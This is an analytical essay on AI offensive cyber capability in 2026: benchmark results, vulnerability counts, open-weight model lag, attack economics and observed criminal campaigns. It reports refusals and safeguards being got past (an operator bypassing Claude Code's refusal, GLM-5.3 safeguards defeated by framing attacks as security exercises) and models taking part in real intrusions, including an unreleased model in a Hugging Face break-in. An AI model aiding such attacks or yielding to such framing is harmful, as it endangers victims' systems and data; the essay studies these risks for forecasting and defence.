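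AISLE had already done much of the work by picking out the relevant code. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models got detailed context, including hints about what to look for. Fort acknowledged that the test did not show small models could search a whole program unaided. That search can be expensive. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

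A critic then pointed out that one of the small models still reported the FreeBSD flaw after the fix. AISLE gave six models the corrected code three times each. Only one classified the code as safe every time, and three were wrong every time. If ten of a program's 10,000 functions contained a serious flaw, a model that caught all ten but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce about 510 reports. Only 2% of them would be real, and someone would have to read the roughly 500 false ones too.

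Mythos Preview seems to have had a real advantage here. According to eWeek, reviewers at Anthropic and independent security firms checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated serious and confirmed 1,587 of them, or about 91%. Epoch AI thinks that fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity may be the model's main improvements in this area. These improvements could matter a great deal because human reviewers have limited time.

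A test in Anthropic's technical post comes closest to comparing models with equal effort. Anthropic ran each model once on roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash the model could cause. In the two mildest categories, which show that a model found a weakness, Opus 4.6 caused 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little over twice as many. In the most severe category, which requires an exploit that takes complete control of the program, Opus 4.6 had no successes and Mythos Preview had ten.

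The best-known evidence against a leap comes from curl, a data-transfer tool with more than twenty billion installations. In May, its lead developer, Stenberg, received a report from someone who had run Mythos Preview on the code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false alarms and one to be an ordinary bug. In the previous eight to ten months, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities.

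Stenberg acknowledged that this was only one program and that the first tools had found the easier bugs. Epoch AI inferred that earlier models had already found what Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. That is consistent with the report, but curl still had many flaws. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, posted in November, Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities so far in 2026, compared with 188 published in the project's whole history up to May. Some of the 81 predate the May report and others may be in newer code, but the short list from a single search was clearly a poor guide to how many flaws remained.

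Curl's later experience also shows that the number of vulnerabilities found depends on who decides what counts as one. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in November. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 of the others as ordinary bugs. Stenberg thought the reports were high in quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily, and he noted that the project had also raised its own standards.

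### The rise in serious CVEs

Counts of published flaws rose sharply after the announcement. Epoch AI tracked CVEs rated high or critical at 21 notable organizations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the Linux project. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI initially found that June's count was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before the announcement. Later revisions raised that earlier record from about 440 to about 490, which lowered the ratio for June to a little over three. Epoch AI put July's total at about five times the revised record.

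Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly figures for every organization that assigns CVE numbers.

| Period | Serious CVEs, all organizations | Serious CVEs, 21 notable organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 1,634 | – |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | – |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | – |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | about 1,550 |
| July 2026 | 5,421 | about 2,500 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 | – |
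| November 2026 | 7,995 | – |

The total for all organizations fell in April, the month of the announcement, and rose fastest in July and August. Several of the 21 organizations where Epoch AI saw the early spike were Glasswing partners with free access to the model. This pattern is consistent with an effect that began with the people who had the model and spread as others got comparable tools, but money could have produced much the same pattern. $100 million would pay for about 5,000 searches the size of the OpenBSD one, and an older model with that budget would probably also have produced a surge.

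It is also uncertain when the rise began. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* shows that monthly counts at large vendors were already climbing in February and March. Some partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement, which may explain part of March's increase but is less likely to explain February's.

Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* criticizes counts based on selected organizations. It found that only 24 of the 100 most prolific sources of CVEs had recently accelerated, and that the overall growth rate had risen in October 2022, before most AI tools for finding vulnerabilities existed. The choice of organizations mattered less by autumn, when the October count across all organizations was more than five times the 2025 average. The rise was real by then, but the count does not show which model caused it or whether a model mattered more than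 money.

The delay between discovering flaws and publishing them misled at least one skeptic. In January, the security company Barracuda forecast 55,000 to 60,000 CVEs for 2026. On May 12, five weeks after the model's release, Barracuda's *The Mythos Hype Index* (2026) gave the model a hype score of 94 because the expected surge had not appeared and fewer than 200 CVEs credited AI models. Five weeks was too short a test, and the credits undercount AI's role because many people who use AI to find a flaw never mention it. The year's total passed 60,000 in September.

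Finding more flaws also doesn't make anyone safer until developers fix them. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's searches had found 1,094 confirmed serious flaws in open-source projects, but had led to only 97 patches. Another wave of critical disclosures came in October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize.

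### A break or a continuation?

The evidence for a break in the trend includes several exploit-writing tests on which earlier models had almost no success, and an index whose 90% interval puts Mythos Preview at least three months ahead. AISI, which doesn't sell models, also found an unusually large jump. Mythos Preview led on tests that other researchers built after Anthropic made its claims.

Those who see no break in the trend point out that GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview on some tests within weeks. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* calls the two results part of a capability curve that was steepening with each release. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for cyber skills, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Forecasters already had trend data on those abilities. AI tools had also been finding old flaws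 in well-tested software since 2025.

GPT-5.5 is weaker evidence for continuity than it looks. It shows that Anthropic had no lasting monopoly, but it was also above the old trend. If Mythos Preview had been a lucky outlier, the next strong model from another company would probably have fallen near the old trend line, and if the whole field had moved up, that model would probably have been above the line too. GPT-5.5 landed between these two expected results. Many people treated "Is Mythos unique?" and "Has the trend changed?" as the same question, but the trend could have changed even if Mythos is not unique.

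### What later models showed

Mythos 5, released in June, scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. On one set of complete simulated attacks, it succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview's lead had been mostly luck, its successor would probably have lost some of that lead. But the two models come from the same developer, so a test that happened to suit one would probably suit the other.

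Later evidence came from outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, and that they used at least three previously unknown flaws across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The models got past the defenses of real companies, which AISI's ranges could not have shown they would do.

Open-weight models offer a rough test of whether the new level lasted. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead in April, the old trend would have reached its level in November. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so on the old trend they would have reached that level between March and June 2027. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. It performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security, according to AISI's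 *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

That is at least four months earlier than the old trend implied, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model slightly better than Mythos Preview. The comparison combines Epoch AI's index with AISI's ranges, so it could easily be off by a few months. If the lead was only three months, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the old trend would have put an open-weight model this strong between November and February, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would not have been early. Still, a lasting jump explains the later models better than a lucky result does.

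Cheng and colleagues' prediction of wide availability also did well. Besides Kimi K3.1 Pro, the evidence includes GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that it scored about where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. In a controlled test described in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. These results came at or slightly before the early end of the predicted window. If GPT-5.5 counts, even though OpenAI offered it with safeguards, such a model was widely available before Anthropic made the prediction.

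It is harder to tell whether progress also became faster. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on AISI's Zero Energy range, and GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but these results don't answer the question because neither can be expressed as a number of months ahead of the trend.

The general index has moved unevenly. GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on the trend line in the autumn, but in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic introduced with Mythos 5.2. That score was about five months ahead of the line, although the index measures general ability rather than hacking skill. If one release can put the frontier five months ahead so soon after another was on trend, a seven-month lead in April was a weak basis for predicting a faster pace. A lasting jump and a three-month doubling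 time would not differ by seven months of progress until about April 2027, and telling them apart then will require tests that the best models have not mastered.

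## Why can steady AI progress change attacks late, or suddenly?

Attacks may not rise steadily even when AI models improve steadily. They may change late because most attackers can't use a new model as soon as its developer finishes it, and then need time to build it into their work. They may change suddenly because an attack is worth making only if every necessary step works, the proceeds exceed the cost, and the victim hasn't patched yet. A forecaster who expects attacks to rise in line with test scores will probably predict too many at first and too few later.

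### From the laboratory to the criminal market

A new capability usually first appears in a model that only its developer can run. Attackers can't use it unless they steal the model or break into the developer's systems. Accidents can still happen at this stage, as when an unreleased OpenAI model took part in the break-in at Hugging Face.

The developer may then give selected partners access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a head start for defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) points out that attackers can study a published fix before it reaches users. An attacker with a weaker model can therefore benefit from a stronger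 one that only defenders have.

With general access, anyone can open an account, but attackers have to use the model on the developer's computers, where the developer can filter requests, watch for suspicious activity and close accounts. The developer can also put tighter limits on the model's strongest hacking abilities than on the rest of it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organizations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws.

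Access to a hosted model can also end. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Defenders who relied on the models, and any attackers who did, lost access for nineteen days, until July 1.

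Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Z.ai took more care than most with GLM-5.3. It withheld the weights for two weeks in August 2026 while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen describe several layers of protection, including request screening and monitoring of the model's work. Fasano and colleagues, who work with Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, still got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI also met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, after describing the work to the model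 as a security exercise.

Running an open-weight model still takes resources. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer, so most attackers would have to rent hardware or use a hosting company. Smaller models take longer to catch up with the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match it within a year or less.

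The last stage is a packaged tool that works for customers who know little about hacking or AI, which can bring in many new attackers without any new model. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment. Once everything was ready, each successful attack cost only about $1,000 in computing. A criminal seller with a hundred customers could spread a $100,000 development cost across them at $1,000 each.

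Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, expects criminal services to sell such packages between November 2027 and May 2029, 18 to 36 months after May 2026. Koch bases the forecast on a review of government assessments, industry reports and research, and gives no probability. If the forecast is right, packaging will take longer than the step from restricted access to open weights.

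Packaging AI attack capabilities into tools could be slow, in part because the models are unreliable. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. A customer who bought the tool for lack of expertise may not be able to restart a failed attack or correct its course, as an expert could.

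### How long is the open-weight lag?

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of skill and an open-weight model matching it. Most recent estimates for hacking are between four and seven months.

| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Time horizons of open and closed models | 5.7 |
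| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 against Claude Opus 4.5 on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 against closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5 on new simulated networks | About 5 |

The Decoder reports Lyptus's figure. The last row is the time from Mythos 5's release in June to the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

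How far behind a model appears depends heavily on the test. In AISI's July study, the same open model was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long attacks. AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it has many more of them, but the long attacks are closer to what an intruder has to do.

Estimates of how far open models lag in general ability vary even more. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025. But a comment on *How far behind are open models?* cites METR tests in which Kimi K2, from November 2025, was only about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model nine months older. Developers' models may score better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones, so forecasts that rely only on public benchmarks may understate the lag.

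A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in skill. In July, CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, a model six months behind can handle tasks only about 41% as long as the frontier model can. But the horizons of trailing models are doubling too, so a constant lag delays the danger from each new capability without reducing it. AISI found in December that the gap had broadly held since July, while the models anyone can download had become more skilled.

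Open models also catch up in jumps. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 could not build an exploit that ran an attacker's code for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the leading closed models did so for 20 on average. A month later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found was strong at building complete exploits on its own.

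Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which came out two months earlier. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as crediting every gain to post-training, the further training that a developer gives an existing model. A forecaster who expects open models to close the gap gradually could easily miss a jump like this, even with a good estimate of the average lag.

### Thirty-two steps

Steady improvement can produce a sudden change when an attack has many steps and all of them have to work. AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, has 32. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability

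$$P = p^{32}$$

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 3% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. Raising the success rate of each step by eight percentage points, from 90% to 98%, makes the whole attack about fifteen times as likely to succeed.

The table shows what happens if the chance of failing at a step halves every six months, starting from 20%.

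| Months | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.08% |
| 6 | 90% | 3% |
| 12 | 95% | 19% |
| 18 | 97.5% | 44% |
| 24 | 98.75% | 67% |

Almost no attacks would be completed in the first six months, and the number would then surge over the next year, even though performance on individual steps improved steadily throughout.

Real attacks don't fit the formula exactly, and Kimi K3's results give some idea of how far off it is. If every step were equally hard and the attack ended at the first failure, the average number of steps completed would be

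$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots + p^{32}$$

Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, which implies a success rate of about 95.8% per step and two or three complete attacks in ten attempts. It completed one, which could be bad luck, but other models also fell short. The formula predicts about two complete attacks in ten for Opus 4.6, which completed none, and between four and five for the early version of Mythos Preview, which completed three.

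The likely reason is that the later steps are harder. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If errors were independent, the failures would have been spread along the whole attack. AISI can't tell whether such stalls come from a missing skill or from difficulty sustaining a long plan. If a model lacks just one skill, a successor that learns it could complete many more steps at once, a larger jump than the formula suggests.

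The formula also leaves out second attempts. If a model that succeeds at 90% of steps can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, it gets through 99% of steps and completes 72% of attacks instead of 3%. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted in February that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Better recovery could greatly increase the number of completed attacks even if models got no better at any single step.

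Defenders can prevent those second attempts. If they notice half of all failed steps and stop the attack each time, the 72% falls to 16%. No defenders were watching AISI's network, so the models could make mistakes that a real company might have caught.

The steps of an attack also share a target, so if one step is easy, the others are more likely to be easy too. If half of all networks are easy, with a 99% chance of success at each step, and half are hard, with an 81% chance, the average is still 90%. But an attacker who picks networks at random now succeeds 36% of the time, almost always on the easy ones. Differences between targets therefore make the first successes come earlier and the later rise in success more gradual.

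A low success rate may not deter criminals who can try many targets, because what matters to them is the cost of each successful intrusion. At a 3% success rate, a thousand attempts produce about 30 intrusions.

### When an attack starts to pay

Murphy and Stone start from a simple economic model in which attackers go ahead only if they expect to earn more than they spend:

$$p \times R > C$$

Here *p* is the chance that the attack succeeds, *R* is what a success earns and *C* is the cost of trying. A steady fall in *C* changes nothing while *C* is still above *pR*, but once it drops below *pR*, a whole class of victims becomes worth attacking.

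Suppose similar small firms are each worth an expected $1,000 to an attacker, and an attempt costs $5,000 in skilled labor. If AI halves that cost every six months, no rational criminal attacks these firms for almost fourteen months. After that, all of them are worth attacking. Real firms differ, so attacks would rise over a longer period. If their expected values ranged from $250 to $4,000, the most valuable would become worth attacking after about two months, and the least valuable about two years after that.

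The computing needed for an attack has become cheap. In AISI's tests, a full-length attempt on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far than the others. At GLM-5.2's price, the computing for each successful intrusion would cost about $1,300 even if only 3% of attempts succeeded, and less than $90 if 52% did.

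If an intrusion can earn thousands of dollars, cheaper computing does not remove the main obstacles for most criminals. They still have to build the tools, get into the network, turn stolen access into money and avoid arrest. Anyone forecasting attacks from falling token prices alone would therefore predict a surge too early.

A new method also has to beat the old one before attackers have reason to switch. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argued in September that criminals had little reason to use AI to create zero-days because they still made plenty of money from flaws that had been public for years. Sanabria had seen no increase in zero-day use, but expected criminals to adopt AI quickly if it became able to do the whole job. By this reasoning, better patching of old flaws could lead attackers to switch to AI sooner, even though it makes defenders safer.

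Murphy and Stone give another reason to expect a sharp rise. Many companies spend little on security because nobody has seriously attacked them, and they tend to spend much more only after a successful attack. If AI makes those companies profitable targets, their defenses will still be weak when the first attacks come.

### When exploits arrive before updates

An n-day is useful to an attacker only if the exploit is ready before the victim installs the update. If a company patches before attackers can finish an exploit, writing exploits faster doesn't help them until they can finish before it patches. The next table compares three hypothetical companies when an exploit takes three weeks to write and when it takes two days.

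| Days the company takes to patch | Days exposed if the exploit takes 21 days | Days exposed if the exploit takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 14 | 0 | 12 |
| 60 | 39 | 58 |

The company that patches in two weeks loses the most relative to where it started. It used to be safe from this kind of attack and is now exposed for twelve days, while the slowest company was already exposed for more than a month. Once attackers can write an exploit in two days, cutting that time to two hours adds less than two days of exposure. The effect of faster exploit writing can therefore be large for a while and then level off, even if the models keep improving.

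In Anthropic's June 2026 experiments, Mythos Preview went well past this threshold on some software. It first demonstrated a flaw in the core of Windows after 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). It built eight full exploits from 21 such flaws, the slowest in 5.7 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that one person could now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. Access to Mythos Preview was restricted, but Anthropic found that its public models could also build some of these exploits with their safeguards turned off.

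By October, an open-weight model could do similar work. GLM-5.3's successful attacks on Firefox used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Ament and colleagues allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12. Mozilla ships Firefox updates every week, so even someone who installed each update immediately could have been exposed.

Some protections still worked. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on computing for them. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall offense-defense balance. Their results show how quickly an exploit can be developed, but the number of victims also depends on how many attackers try it and how they get people to visit the malicious page.

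Defenders may find it harder than attackers to speed up. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI can speed up reconnaissance and the search for flaws more easily than monitoring, coordination and patching. It predicts that attackers will gain in the near term, though defenders could come out ahead later.

Defenders can still move the threshold back. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and delivering them sooner. If a vendor published and delivered a fix on the same day, an exploit written in 12 hours would come too late to affect anyone who had updated immediately.

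### The slowest stage and slow adoption

Faster exploit writing may make little difference if something else limits attackers. For example, a ransomware group that could select 200 targets, carry out 5 intrusions and negotiate with 20 victims each month would complete only 5 attacks a month. Doubling the number of targets it could select would change nothing, because the group couldn't break into more of them. An AI agent that raised the number of intrusions to 100 would raise the number of attacks to 20, the most victims the group could negotiate with.

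The slowest-stage argument therefore implies a delay followed by a limited jump. To use it, a forecaster has to know which stage is slowest. Anthropic says that reverse engineering, working out from a patch what flaw it fixes, used to be the step most limited by scarce expertise, and that this is largely no longer true. If so, attackers who depended on that skill should gain quickly, while those who exploit old flaws may gain little.

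In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe disputes that one slow stage holds most criminals back. Saxe thinks private AI agents could change much of the criminal economy by helping with several tasks at once. In Saxe's view, one person could manage teams of agents through the stages of an intrusion. If Saxe is right, attacks could rise before AI masters the hardest stage. For example, the imaginary ransomware group could carry out twice as many attacks if every stage became twice as fast.

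*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives a broader reason to expect delay. It distinguishes progress in AI methods from developing useful products and getting them adopted, and argues that adoption is limited by how quickly people and institutions change. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to reorganize production around it. On this view, forecasters who know that a model can carry out an attack still know little about when many attackers will use it.

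Criminal groups may adopt AI faster than legitimate organizations because they don't need approval from a compliance department, and a failed experiment would harm them less than it would harm a hospital. But they still have to learn new tools, trust them and fit them into a business that already makes money. Phishing gangs took years to make routine use of language models after OpenAI warned about GPT-2, although those early models were also much worse.

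Defenders also adopt new capabilities slowly, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is reassuring only if attackers are at least as slow. If attackers take a year to adopt a capability and defenders take three, the balance shifts toward offense in the meantime.

Adoption can start slowly and still rise suddenly. If 1% of criminal groups use an agentic attack framework today and that share doubles every six months, it will reach 4% after one year and 32% after two and a half years. Half of the groups using the framework by then will have adopted it in the previous six months.

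The evidence from 2026 fits parts of each argument. Sanabria's observation in September supports slow adoption, but it came only a few weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The wave of critical flaws called "Black October" looks more like a sudden change. Lambert cites a report that it strained incident responders, but takes this as a sign of the system working, with more people trying to fix the internet's software. The strain also suggests that defenders have a slowest stage of their own, which more discoveries could overload even before criminals make much use of AI.

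### From benchmark scores to expected harm

Some researchers have tried to combine capability, adoption and damage in one estimate. The basic calculation is a product:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{loss per success}$$

The safety non-profit SaferAI built nine models of this kind for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each divides a particular kind of attack into steps. The inputs include AI scores on Cybench, which uses problems from hacking competitions, and on BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies paid people to find. Experts then estimate what a given score would mean for the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage.

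SaferAI used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. It also asked language models to play the part of experts. This is cheaper, but the models may repeat the same mistakes. SaferAI then sampled thousands of combinations from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of possible harm. In the results, AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, though how it did so varied by kind of attack.

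An invented example shows how such a model works and how uncertain its output can be. Without AI, 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, so expected harm is $40 million a year. Experts estimate that a new AI model would increase the number of groups by 30%, double the attempts per group and make each attempt 1.5 times as likely to succeed, with no change in the loss per success. Expected harm would then rise 3.9 times, to $156 million a year.

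Suppose each of the four estimates has a 90% range from half to twice its central value. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total runs from $39 million to $624 million, or from no increase to almost sixteen times the original harm. If the experts all err in the same direction, for instance because they all misjudge how quickly criminals adopt new tools, the range widens to about $10 million to $2.5 billion.

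The weakest part of these models is the conversion from a test score to a prediction of what real attackers will do. SaferAI had to rely on experts for this step because nobody has a large set of real attacks with known AI model scores, attacker skill and outcomes. The conversion also gives no further guidance once AI models score near 100%. A forecast that multiplies the chances of success at each step can be badly wrong if the steps are not independent, as in the example of easy and hard networks.

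Still, separate estimates of factors such as AI capability and the number of attempted attacks are easier to correct than a single estimate of harm. If attempts rise half as fast as the experts predicted, a forecaster can lower that estimate without lowering the estimate of what the AI can do.

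## How has attacker behavior changed since 2025?

Attackers exploited many more newly disclosed flaws in 2026 than in 2025, and some turned published patches into attacks within days. They also used AI agents for larger parts of some intrusions. It is much less clear that attacking has become cheaper relative to defending, because the best data cover exploited flaws, not victims, losses or costs.

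### The campaigns of 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000, though it is unclear from Anthropic's account how much the victims paid. With the agent, one person had apparently done work that would otherwise have required a team.

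The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November relied on AI even more. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to target about thirty organizations and broke into a few of them. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the model exploited vulnerabilities, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and human input was needed only at a few key moments.

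CSIS calls this a significant development but considers another case more typical. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, one capable operator directed every stage but used Claude Code and ChatGPT to speed up the work, including reconnaissance across hundreds of servers. Claude Code refused to help at first, but the operator got past the refusal and moved on to the live intrusion within 40 minutes.

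All three campaigns fit Murphy and Stone's view that a shortage of skilled labor had been holding attackers back. But they can't show whether intrusions rose overall. Anthropic could describe its two cases in detail because the attackers used its service, and it had no similar view of attackers who ran open-weight models or used no AI.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account got a risk score from 0 to 100 based on how dangerous the user seemed, how much Claude had helped with the harmful request, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

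Most of these users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of them used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move through a network after breaking in, but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Between the two halves of the year, use of Claude to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The median user employed 16 techniques in both halves, so attackers seem to have changed which techniques they used more than how many.

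Guru and colleagues add the score's components instead of multiplying them, so a user who builds working malware scores high even if there is no sign of a victim. That makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it means the rise from 33% to 56% could have happened without any increase in the number of successful attacks.

The sample may also have changed. Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to analyze, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Detection could explain the whole rise only if medium- and high-risk accounts had become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones. That would be a big change for one year, but it could have happened if investigators had started looking harder for agents inside networks. The share of medium- and high-risk accounts would also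 rise if low-risk users left for other models.

### From an unused zero-day to automatic exploits

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it in a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, but only for someone who already had a valid password. Google alerted the vendor and thinks it may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered the attack.

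The first known case of its kind had no known victims. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which contained textbook explanations and an invented severity rating. A more careful criminal could have deleted both, leaving Google much less reason to suspect AI, so earlier cases may have gone unrecognized.

In September, Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that this changed in November. Google found an agentic attack framework called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed. The framework used several language models to turn new patches for popular web applications into exploits, then launched them with no person involved. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

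The server also held data stolen from victims, but the operator may have stolen it with the ordinary break-in tools that were also there, not with the AI framework. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) notes that a comment in the configuration file called the system a pilot. Google found the system only because its operator was careless, so other attackers may have made the same change before Google reported it in November.

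A campaign against PaperCut, a maker of print management software, had clearer consequences. In late August 2026, attackers were exploiting two zero-day flaws in its servers. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. Another campaign began four days after disclosure and hit hundreds of organizations. In one of them, the attackers gained control of the network within minutes. GreyNoise, which tracked the campaign, believes the attackers used language models to build their exploits. Even if GreyNoise is wrong, the victims had less than a week to install the patch.

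Other groups have automated parts of their intrusions with openly available frameworks, including ARTEX. One group used such a framework during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector, and another scanned a wide range of organizations in Asia for vulnerabilities from late August to early October. Google's analysts found that these tools "trade stealth for velocity," leaving traces that make them easier to detect. The attackers still rely mostly on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, which supports CSIS's argument that AI has so far changed the speed and cost of attacks more than their nature.

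### More n-days, then a jump in zero-days

Google's figures on exploited flaws are more useful than individual cases because they count flaws whether or not the attackers used AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on September 30, 2026, reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Greig reports that attackers exploited 141 distinct flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

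Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws, "rather than a flood of new zero-days." Yet it counted 22 zero-days in August, against an average of 8 a month in 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the average for January to August as 11 a month. The group's separate review of 2025 counted 90 zero-days that year. Subtracting the zero-days from the totals gives a rough count of n-days.

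| Distinct flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
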